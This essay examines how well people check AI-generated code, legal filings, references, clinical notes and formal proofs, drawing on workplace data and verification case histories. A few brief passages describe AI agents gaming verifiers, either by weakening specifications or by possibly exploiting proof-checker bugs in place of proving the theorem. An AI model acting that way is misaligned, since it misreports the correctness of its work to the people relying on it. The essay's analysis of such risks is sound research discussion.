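In an experiment, the researcher decides how much code each person reviews and how long they have. At work, the amount depends on how much code everyone else produces, which AI has sharply increased. Workplace records can show how reviewers respond to the increase, but they rarely show how many errors reviewers miss.

### A company that doubled its output

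The most detailed record comes from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, using data on 802 developers.

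Output per active developer had doubled by April 2026, ten months after the announcement. The company's pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but its reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold in number, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table converts these percentages into counts, scaled to 100 pull requests in early 2025, assuming the percentages and the growth figure cover the same period.

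| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |
| With an AI review | 19 | 260 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the percentage they commented on fell by almost half. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The number of pull requests that nobody reviewed grew ninefold.

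These reviewers had twice as many changes to review, and the changes were longer, so they probably read many of them less closely. Still, someone who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong.

Waiting times also suggest that reviewers were overloaded. Before volume grew, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests that received a written human comment took at least 63 hours. This figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because more of them skipped review with written human comments. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by routing work around human reviewers, not by reviewing faster.

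The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit developers' use of it, so output may well grow less elsewhere.

### What a flat revert rate measures

He and colleagues also looked for signs that more faulty code was getting through. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored pull request, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

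This is good evidence against a sudden fall in quality. If unreviewed changes had often broken the product, developers would have reverted many of them within days, and the share of reverts would have risen. But developers revert a change only if someone notices the error, traces it to that change and finds undoing it easier than correcting it. The loop that leaves December out of the annual total might go unnoticed until January. By then other code could depend on it, so a developer would probably just change the 11 to a 12, a bug fix that wouldn't raise the revert rate.

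Growing volume also makes late reverts look rarer than they are. The company's pull requests grew by an average of about 9% a month. If a typical error took six months to surface, its revert would be counted against a monthly total about 1.7 times as large as when the error was merged. The share of reverts would then understate the true rate by about 40%.

The researchers also estimated, less reassuringly, that at the level of AI use developers had reached by April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They had no data from the company's bug tracker, so they can't say whether developers were clearing old bugs or repairing new ones. They also identified bug fixes mainly from pull request titles, which AI tools write more uniformly than people do.

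Measuring the errors that reviewers missed would require someone to search a sample of the merged code for them. He and his colleagues had no data from such a search.

### Comments in open-source AI projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, reports a similar decline across many organisations. The researchers collected pull requests from 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared pull requests from early 2024, before coding agents were common, with those from October 2025 to June 2026.

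In early 2024, reviewers wrote about four comments for every thousand lines of code they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of that level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes. The other changes include some AI-assisted code, because the researchers could identify AI use only where a tool had left a trace, such as a signature.

These figures seem to show that reviewers pay less attention to AI code, although AI-assisted changes were also longer. Readers can calculate the number of comments per change from the paper's monthly totals. The figures exclude accounts that submit very large numbers of changes.

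| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

AI-assisted changes received as many comments as other changes, and fewer per line only because they were longer. Comments per change had fallen by about a quarter since early 2024, so most of the decline in comments per line came from changes getting longer.

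Some of the extra lines may not have needed reading, since the count includes automatically generated files. AI reviewers may also have made some of the comments that people would otherwise have made. But if the extra lines contain errors as often as the rest, reviewers are probably missing more errors. The inspectors in Russell's data found far fewer errors per line when they read faster.

### Why the gap in review rates disappears

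The share of changes that received any human review was much steadier. It stayed at roughly 80% for changes with no trace of AI and was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones. This gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors. In June 2026, people reviewed 71% of AI-assisted changes and 79% of others when every change counted equally, but 78% of both with the contributor weighting.

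An invented example with two projects shows how this can happen.

| | Regular contributors | Other changes reviewed | AI-assisted changes reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large project | 20 | 720 of 900 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Small project | 2 | 30 of 100 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Every change counted equally | | 75% | 55% |
| Projects weighted by contributors | | 75% | 75% |

Neither project treats AI-assisted changes differently. The small project reviews little of anything and produces half of the AI-assisted changes, which lowers their overall review rate. In the real data, the disappearing gap similarly suggests that AI-assisted changes are concentrated in projects that have few regular contributors, produce a lot of code and review less of it. It gives little sign that reviewers skip a change because AI helped to write it. The unweighted figure is still the right one for estimating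 how much AI code goes unreviewed.

Another analysis of public code found that people had started to review more of the changes AI agents submit. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report that over half of the agents' merged changes had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the 14% typical of changes written by people. However, they warn that some of their results reverse depending on whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer or as someone checking their own work. That developer was the only person to examine 40% of the agents' changes.

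They also cite research by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. The records therefore conflict on whether people are reviewing a smaller share of AI code. The evidence that they comment less on each line is stronger.

### Audits of what developers understand

Comments are an indirect measure of attention, and a developer can understand a change without commenting on it. *Comprehension Audits* proposes testing understanding directly at companies that use AI to develop more advanced AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a software component, and question the people responsible at short notice. Those people couldn't use AI to answer, and at least one of them would have to explain each important part. If nobody could explain a part, the company would pause any release that depended on the work until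 somebody could.

The audits could cover a small random sample. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance.

The proposal is untested, and passing an audit wouldn't mean the work was correct. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an engineer passes despite misanalysing an odd test result, because they understand the work and recognise the flaw when questioned. Audits could show that a team no longer understands its own code, but they couldn't estimate how many errors its reviewers miss.

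### How thoroughly developers say they read

Pull request records don't cover the checking developers do before they submit a change. For *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh who use AI coding tools, about three quarters of them software engineers. These are their answers about how they read AI-generated code before running it.

| | Share of respondents |
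|---|---|
| Read every line thoroughly | 25.0% |
| Read it, but expect to miss subtle errors | 44.8% |
| Skim it or run it immediately | 30.2% |

All but one respondent had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Most respondents (73%) checked code by running it and looking at the output, and only 27% used automated tests of individual parts. Basili and Selby's testers missed many wrong results in the output they were looking at, so running a program is a weak substitute for reading it.

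About half of people with eight or more years of programming experience read every line thoroughly, compared with 10% to 13% of those with less experience. People who read carefully also reported accepting fewer buggy programs. This doesn't show that careful reading prevented the bugs, since both answers came from the same people, who could report only the bugs they eventually noticed.

The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks and Facebook groups, so the percentages may not apply to developers in Bangladesh generally, let alone elsewhere. Respondents may also exaggerate how carefully they read. The reported questions concern only AI-generated code, so the answers can't show whether these developers read a colleague's code more thoroughly.

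### An AI reviewer at OpenAI

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI was using an AI reviewer on every pull request in its internal repositories by November 2025. More than 80% of developers' reactions to the AI's reviews were positive.

The company had to choose how readily the reviewer should flag problems. When Trębacz's team asked GPT-5 to list every possible issue, it found more real ones but also raised more false alarms. The team trained the reviewer to concentrate on problems developers would want to fix, because developers would ignore a tool that was often wrong. Positive reactions suggest this worked, but they don't measure the detection rate, because developers can't react to a comment the reviewer never made.

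Trębacz said that people were beginning to rely on the AI reviewer and might assume that code it approved was safe to release. The AI writer and reviewer are part of the same model, Codex, so they may share blind spots. OpenAI was tracking how often problems remained, and Trębacz didn't think over-reliance was a prominent problem at the time. Some OpenAI researchers have since gone further. *Comprehension Audits* quotes one of them, Daniel Selsam, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

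Trębacz's experience also qualifies the earlier argument that a reported flaw is much easier to confirm than to find. Several times she thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and discovered only after an hour's work that it was right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade the comments also found them hard to judge, because they hadn't written the code and weren't responsible for it. The missing December payment is easy to confirm, but a reviewer may have to understand two modules to confirm a flaw in how they interact.

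### Fabricated citations in court filings

Comparable records for prose mostly cover the parts that can be checked as right or wrong. The best known is a database of court decisions about filings that contained material invented by AI, usually citations to nonexistent cases. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started it in 2025. By 23 November 2026 he had identified 2,334 cases involving such filings, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

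In each case, the court caught an error that the person who filed the document had missed. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he doesn't track every fake citation or every use of AI in court, so the database can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain fabrications, or how many fabrications nobody has noticed. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, adds that most people in these cases represent themselves, so the cases are weak evidence about how carefully lawyers check.

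New cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had recorded 117 for the fourth quarter by 23 November, a rate that would give about 200 for the whole quarter, though he may still add older cases. He told Robert that better AI tools were the main reason. If so, the tools are making fewer of these errors, and people may be no better at catching them.

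Fabricated cases are also among the easiest legal errors to confirm. Hicks points out that AI can make arguments that subtly hurt the client, and a court would have no reason to record those as fabrications. The count of fabrications could keep falling while such arguments became more common.

### Fabricated references in research papers

Scientific references are a better measure of errors that survive review, because a researcher can check them all without waiting for complaints. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, and conservatively estimates that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were to nonexistent works. Moderators at public archives, and the journals that later published some of the papers, had caught only a fraction of these errors.

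Anyone can check whether a cited paper exists by searching for its title, without following a difficult argument, and software can do the same for a whole reference list. The invented references went unnoticed mainly because nobody had checked them, so more checking would help more than greater expertise. They were especially common in papers by small teams and early-career researchers, who may have had fewer colleagues to read a draft.

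### Machine-drafted clinical notes

Many clinicians now use software that records a consultation and drafts the notes, which they correct before adding them to the patient's record. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, describes a test of such software on spoken orthodontic records in which one program changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes.

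Human review reportedly reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If these are shares of notes, review removed all such errors from about seven in eight of the faulty notes. That is better than almost any result in the code experiments, but someone correcting a transcript can usually compare it with a recording or a memory of what was said. Many of the errors are also simple slips, such as a wrong word or number, which people find easily in code and spreadsheets too.

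Newer software also summarises the conversation, and its errors are harder to find. By one estimate in the review, 1.47% of sentences in the notes are invented, and 3.45% of the sentences spoken are wrongly left out. Of the invented sentences, 44% could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. At those rates, three 50-sentence notes would contain about one such sentence. O'Kane and colleagues say omissions may be particularly hard to notice, as they are for code reviewers who have no specification.

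Several studies found that clinicians spent less time on notes after they started using the software, while the notes grew longer. Clinicians presumably save much of this time by typing less, but they may also be reading each sentence less carefully. O'Kane and colleagues found few measurements of how much editing the drafts need, and much of the evidence on errors comes from simulations.

### Volume or the kind of artifact

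The company's figures allow a rough test of whether volume alone can explain the decline. Suppose each reviewer can comment on a fixed number of pull requests a month, regardless of what they contain. With 1.5 times as many reviewers and 3.1 times as many pull requests, the share with a written human comment should have fallen from 39% to about 19%, and it fell to 21%. By the same calculation, the share with any human review should have fallen from 89% to 43%. It fell only to 68%, because reviewers approved far more changes without comment.

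AI authorship explains little of this. He et al. compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones were just as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments. This fits the laboratory finding that people look longer at code labelled as AI-written. AI review also reached all developers at about the same time. After June 2025 it covered 82% of pull requests, whether or not their authors used AI.

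Volume is therefore the best explanation for the decline in code review. It is harder to say whether prose or pictures would fare better under the same pressure. Citations and medical instructions are parts of a document that must be exact, and errors in them survive even when checking is easy. None of these records covers images or measures how well editors judge the quality of prose. Such a record would be hard to compile because there is no equivalent of a code revert or a court decision to mark a picture as mediocre, and clients can reject a sound picture as a matter of taste.

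The type of output may still affect how quickly its volume grows. AI agents can test their own code and revise it until it passes, so they can produce a lot of it without human help. Tests and AI reviewers also give a company a reason to accept code that no person has read. An editor whose writers tripled their output would have fewer automatic checks, and might have to publish a smaller share of it or read it faster.

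## Case histories of formally verified software

A machine-checked proof justifies accepting unread code better than a passing test does, because a test covers one input and a proof can cover all of them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would much rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. He argues that it doesn't matter if the AI invents nonsense, since the proof checker will reject a bad proof and the AI will have to try again.

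That is a good reason not to review the proofs. But a proof only shows that a program meets its specification under certain assumptions, and someone still has to check the specification and the assumptions. People have used verified software long enough to find errors in it and see where those errors were.

### What a proof of a sorting routine establishes

Suppose a company wants a verified routine that sorts a list of payments from smallest to largest. Someone first writes a specification. An obvious one is that the output *b* must satisfy

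*b*₁ ≤ *b*₂ ≤ … ≤ *b*ₙ

The proof also needs a model, which describes in logic what each instruction in the program does. A person or an AI system uses the model to prove that the routine's output meets the specification for every possible input, and a proof checker then checks each step. If the checker accepts the proof, the output will be in order even for lists that nobody would think to test.

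But a routine that always returns an empty list also meets this specification, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same payments as the input. It has to require each amount to appear equally often in both lists. Requiring only that the lists have the same length and that every amount in one appear in the other isn't enough. Given payments of 30, 10 and 30, a routine could then return 10, 10 and 30, and the company would lose track of 20.

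A proof checker will accept a valid proof that the routine meets one of the weaker specifications. A programmer who set out to sort payments has probably written a routine that sorts them, but such a proof doesn't guarantee that it does, and people who hear that the routine is "verified" may not look any further.

Even with the right specification, the proof relies on assumptions that it doesn't prove, which together are called its trusted base. The model might allow numbers of any size, while the computer can only store numbers up to a maximum. Another program might change the list during the sort. The compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, might have a bug, and so might the processor or the proof checker.

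### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware. An error in it can undermine every program on the computer. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its 8,700 lines of C always follow an abstract specification of what the kernel should do.

They proved this in two stages, first showing that a detailed design followed the abstract specification and then that the C code followed the design. To produce the design, they wrote a prototype in Haskell, a programming language suited to mathematical reasoning, and translated it automatically into the proof assistant Isabelle.

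Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof about 20, including nine for tools and libraries. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed seL4, estimates it could repeat the whole project in under ten person-years.

Before the C proof began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 defects in the code. The proof found another 144, or about 1.7 per hundred lines. That is not far below the rate Panko gives for untested code, so a proof would probably find fewer defects in a heavily tested program.

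None of the 144 was a flaw in the algorithms, because the team had already removed those in the first stage. That stage led to about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the design. About half related to bugs, such as a missing check on user input, and the rest made the proof easier. Trying to prove that two descriptions of the kernel agree can therefore expose mistakes in the specification too, but not a misunderstanding that both descriptions share.

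If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel can't crash or loop forever, and a malicious program can't take it over with a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory). Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware and 600 lines of assembly code were correct. They left about 1,200 lines of start-up code out of the proof, and relied on testing for the instructions that clear the processor's caches.

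They also concede that their proof doesn't guarantee that the specification describes what users expect, but they argue that the specification is much easier to reason about than the code. In Isabelle's notation, the specification takes 4,900 lines and the C code takes 15,000. The team later proved that the specification has certain security properties, which are even simpler to state, and extended the proofs to the compiled program.

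### CompCert and three distributed systems

The original seL4 proof assumed a correct compiler, and most compilers have bugs. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program should. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq.

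In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and several other compilers on randomly generated programs. When two compilers produced programs that behaved differently, at least one compiler had to be wrong. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, sometimes turned a valid program into a faulty one without any warning.

CompCert's errors of this kind were in its front end, which reads and simplifies the original program. The proof did not yet cover that part. After the developers fixed the errors, the researchers found no more in about six years of computer time. The other compilers also had such errors in their optimising stages, but the researchers found none in CompCert's, which the proof covered.

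"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports a gap in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The compiler sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available, and the proof allowed this because the model left out that limit. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, rejected the instruction, so the error did little harm.

A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, and verifying it usually means proving that its protocol, the rules for those exchanges, keeps the data consistent. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used testing and code review to find 16 bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

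| Where the bug was | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the system to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocol | 0 |

The proofs had worked, but the verified parts depended on assumptions about their surroundings that didn't always hold. Reading the specification more carefully would have done little to catch the 11 bugs in the connecting code. Testing was more useful. The researchers built testing tools that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

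### When the model differs from the program

In a similar recent case, AI agents wrote a file-compression program and proved it correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how a tester then used Claude to help run it 105 million times on generated inputs. The tester found no memory errors in the program's own code, but did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One could let an attacker make the program unavailable. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

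A proof can also be about something other than the code people run. Category Labs has been verifying parts of its Monad blockchain since early 2025. Its *finding bugs that frontier models miss* uses one feature, reserve balance, to show that verification can find faults in a design but can miss faults if the implementation differs from the verified model.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn in *The proof is in the spec* that this is a particular risk when AI writes the model. If an AI system reads a program and describes it in Lean, any proof is about the AI's interpretation of the program, which might leave out what happens after an error. Both work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification, but they support the point with other researchers' results.

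Raft is a protocol that lets several computers agree on the order of events. One team asked Claude to model the version of Raft in Etcd, a widely used database. Claude's model passed every check, but it closely followed the one in the original Raft paper and reflected little of Etcd's version. Such models from leading AI systems scored almost 100% for syntax and about 46% for matching the real code.

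Developers can reduce the risk by using fixed rules to translate programs into models, so that correcting a rule fixes the error everywhere. They can also run the program and the model on the same random inputs and compare the results, which catches some differences with little effort but doesn't prove that the two match.

### Proofs about compiled code

Another remedy is to prove properties of the compiled program directly, that is, of the machine instructions the processor runs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project of this kind. In October 2026, Anthropic and the startup Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

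The proofs started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes. A fuzz test can show only that the library survived the inputs it received. The proofs show that the test program will finish without a crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code) on any input under 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs and took a few weeks.

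The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to a report on the Russian technology site OpenNET (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). One program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. That is too much for people to review, but they don't have to, because Rocq checked the proofs.

People still need to check what Claude proved. The specifications were converted automatically from the fuzz tests, which should make them much easier to check than 239 specifications written one at a time. A reviewer mainly has to examine the conversion method, the model of the computer and whether each test uses the important parts of its library. Anthropic is publishing selected proofs and previously unreleased trusted components, and has invited outsiders to verify the work.

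The model describes a program running alone, without parallel threads, on Linux with a fixed amount of memory and a RISC-V processor. The proofs don't cover the same library compiled for a laptop with a different kind of processor. They also don't show that the library's answers are right. The program that leaves December out of the annual total would pass, because it never crashes.

seL4's proof covered the full behaviour of one program, while Anthropic's project proved a much weaker property of many. Even so, the attempt to prove it found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the library libexpat. Claude patched some of the programs before proving them safe, and those proofs cover only the patched versions.

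Other teams have begun to verify compiled code for more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about an entire program on x86, which many laptops and servers use. Leip says working on compiled code greatly reduces the trusted base, partly because the proof no longer depends on the compiler. The method also works for programs written in different languages.

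Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond ruling out crashes and proves security properties of the code that the messaging app Signal uses for encryption. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. AI agents wrote 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of the processor. An AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and Lean accepted only proofs that matched the approved version of them.

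### When AI writes the specification

If an AI system writes the specification as well as the program and the proof, "verified" can mean very little. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) repeated a method from Li and colleagues (2025). Claude Opus 4.7 solved programming exercises in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and other software translated the solutions into Python.

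In Dafny, a programmer uses a postcondition to state what a piece of code must achieve. For the sorting routine, the postcondition would be that the output is in order and contains each amount as often as the input does. Vempaty and colleagues counted how many of the accepted programs had a postcondition, and how many had one that used a definition from the separate specification.

| Set of exercises | Programs accepted by the verifier | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs whose postcondition used the specification |
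|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | about 11% | 2.3% |

The last column exaggerates the problem, since a programmer can write a good postcondition without using the separate specification. The middle column is more worrying, because about nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition. The verifier had proved that these programs would finish, for example, but nothing general about whether their answers were right.

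Claude was following instructions, since the example in its prompt also had no postcondition. The example had only expected results, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the practice of reporting only how many programs the verifier accepts.

Their own system rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of exercises, and 14.8% failed on another. If the tests and tools were correct, the specifications for these programs didn't match what the exercises required. Some failures may have come from the tests or from the translation into another programming language.

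AI-written specifications can also exclude inputs that the program should handle. *VERINA* (2025) presents a set of exercises in writing programs, specifications and proofs in Lean, and describes one such mistake. An AI model's specification required a number *k* to be less than the number of different values in a list, although *k* could also equal it. With five different values, a proof using this specification would cover *k* up to 4 but not 5. This resembles the mistaken 11 in the payments program, but testing the inputs that the specification allows would not reveal the mistake, because 5 is not among them.

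Having another AI model check the specifications only partly helps. Tolmach and Klaus describe a study in which AI-written specifications for Rust programs left out assumptions about inputs, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures.

Training could make this worse. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an AI agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. A human programmer is unlikely to write a sorting routine that returns an empty list, but an AI system under enough pressure to satisfy the verifier might. If the specification were too weak to rule that out, nothing else would require the routine to sort.

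### Whether people have less to check

In these cases, verification removed the need to review the proofs and much of the need to review the code for the proved properties. The best evidence is that Yang and colleagues found no new errors in CompCert using the same tests that exposed errors in every other compiler. People still had to review the specification, the model and the code around the verified parts.

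The part people still have to review may be long, even if it is much shorter than the proofs. At the recommended speed for code inspections, reading the 26,000 trusted lines in DeepMind's project would take 130 to 260 hours. But much of the work is reusable, since other projects can use the same description of a processor. Engineers can also test that description against a real processor.

Specifications are probably easiest to check when the same simple requirement applies to many programs. "This program never crashes" means much the same for an image library as for a spreadsheet. A queue shared by several programs is harder to specify. Tolmach and Klaus list some of the decisions that must be made before writing the specification, such as which operations cannot be interrupted, whether the computer can run out of memory, and whether items must leave in the order they arrived.

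Reviewers also benefit from having something to compare the specification with, as Basili and Selby's code readers did. Succinct, a cryptography company, used Claude to verify the mathematics in one of its papers. Its account, *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, reports that putting each Lean theorem beside its English version made review significantly easier. Writing the trusted base was harder than producing the proofs. The work also revealed a technical error, with no practical effect, in 30 pages of dense mathematics.

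Reviewers can also test a specification before trying to prove that a program meets it. Vempaty and colleagues recommend a method from another group that turns a postcondition into a program and runs it on right and wrong answers. For the faulty sorting specification, a reviewer could enter the payments 30, 10 and 30 with the output 10, 10 and 30, and see that the specification accepts this wrong answer. This is much easier than noticing a missing requirement by reading, which people do badly in the experiments on specifications. The method only exposes a flaw if someone thinks of a wrong answer that the specification accepts, though an AI system could suggest many wrong answers to try.

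The total human effort needed to check verified software may grow even if each program takes less. Keles argues that people used to trust verified software partly because verifying it was so much work. Researchers staked their reputations on it, others reviewed it and built on it, and even then seL4 and CompCert had bugs (*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, 2026). AI has made proofs easier to produce, and Keles guesses that there may now be a thousand times as much "formally verified" software. Few of the new specifications will get as much scrutiny as seL4's.

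Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved. He also thinks correctness gets harder to define closer to the user, and compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can prove that a button is always visible, but they can't write a specification that determines whether people will find the screen pleasant to use.

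## Case histories of proofs checked by people and by machines

An error in a pure mathematics proof rarely has visible effects, whereas a faulty program may crash or give a customer the wrong total, prompting someone to look for the bug. Before proof assistants, an error in a proof was usually discovered only if a reader noticed it, and expert readers missed some errors for years.

### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

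In 1879 the English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries have the same colour. Mathematicians accepted the proof for 11 years before an error was found.

Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe set that country aside, coloured the rest of the map and then had to put the country back. If its neighbours already used all four colours, he had to free one. He could turn a red neighbour green by swapping red and green throughout the connected chain of red and green countries containing it. This swap never gives two neighbouring countries the same colour.

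When a country had five neighbours, Kempe's proof sometimes needed two colour swaps at once. Each swap works on its own, but one can alter the chain that the other depends on. In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which making both swaps gives two neighbouring countries the same colour. A reader who checked each swap separately would have found nothing wrong. Parnas expected this kind of surprise from interacting software modules.

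Peter Guthrie Tait published a different proof of the four color theorem in 1880, and its gap also went unnoticed for 11 years. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer, and Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked proof in 2005.

Nobody knows how many mathematicians read Kempe's argument closely enough to have had a chance of finding the mistake, so a detection rate can't be calculated from the eleven years it went unnoticed.

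### The referees of the Kepler conjecture

Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof that consisted of about 250 pages of mathematics and a large body of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of 12 referees. After four years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't certify all the computer calculations. They had run out of energy for the task. The journal published the proof in 2005.

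The 99% was the referees' impression, and nobody could test it. They hadn't found a serious error, but they hadn't finished looking either.

Hales responded by leading a project to check the whole proof with proof assistants, which finished in 2014. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, it took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. During the project, his team published a list of errors in the original proof, all of which they could repair.

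Proofs of this size no longer take decades of human work. Hales reports that Anthropic's AI took 11 days to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.

### A proof whose author had doubts

In December 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, published a challenge called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, to formalise a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen so that a computer could check the proof. He thought it might be his most important theorem, but he still had doubts about the proof and knew that study groups working through the theory had stopped before the hard part.

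Volunteers led by Johan Commelin took up the challenge. The Aperiodical reported about six months later that they had verified the hard part. They finished verifying the whole theorem in July 2022, confirming that the proof was right. Scholze said he had also learned from the work why his argument succeeded, which he hadn't understood when he issued the challenge.

He was the person best placed to judge this proof, and he still couldn't settle his doubts by rereading it.

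### What a proof assistant checks

Lean's verdict on a proof comes from a small program called the kernel, which checks every step against fixed rules of logic. The kernel doesn't know what the theorem is supposed to mean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, lists what people need to establish before they trust AI-written Lean code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His list comes down to four questions:

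- Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove exactly that statement?
- Does the proof depend on a bug in the kernel?

Compiling a proof can be a practical obstacle to checking it. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claim about the proof until the company lent him one with 96 processor cores.

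The third question arises because a long file could change a definition or add the theorem itself as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Software can check for both. Kernel bugs were widely discussed in 2026, according to Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem it was given. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has never seen an agent try this unless someone told it to. The usual precaution is to run several checkers written by different programmers, in the hope that they don't share a bug. Breitner went further and wrote a checker that comes with a proof of its correctness.

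Software can therefore do most of the work on the last three questions, but someone who knows the mathematics has to answer the first.

### Theorems that don't mean what they seem to

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. To state it in Lean, someone needs a definition of a prime. Suppose they remember the schoolroom phrase "divisible by 1 and itself" and write

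*p* is prime if 1 divides *p* and *p* divides *p*

They have left out the word "only". Every positive whole number passes this test, so every even number *n* is the sum of two "primes", namely 1 and *n* − 1. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and the proof would be correct, but it would be a proof of something trivial. The definition should be

*p* is prime if *p* > 1 and every divisor of *p* is either 1 or *p*

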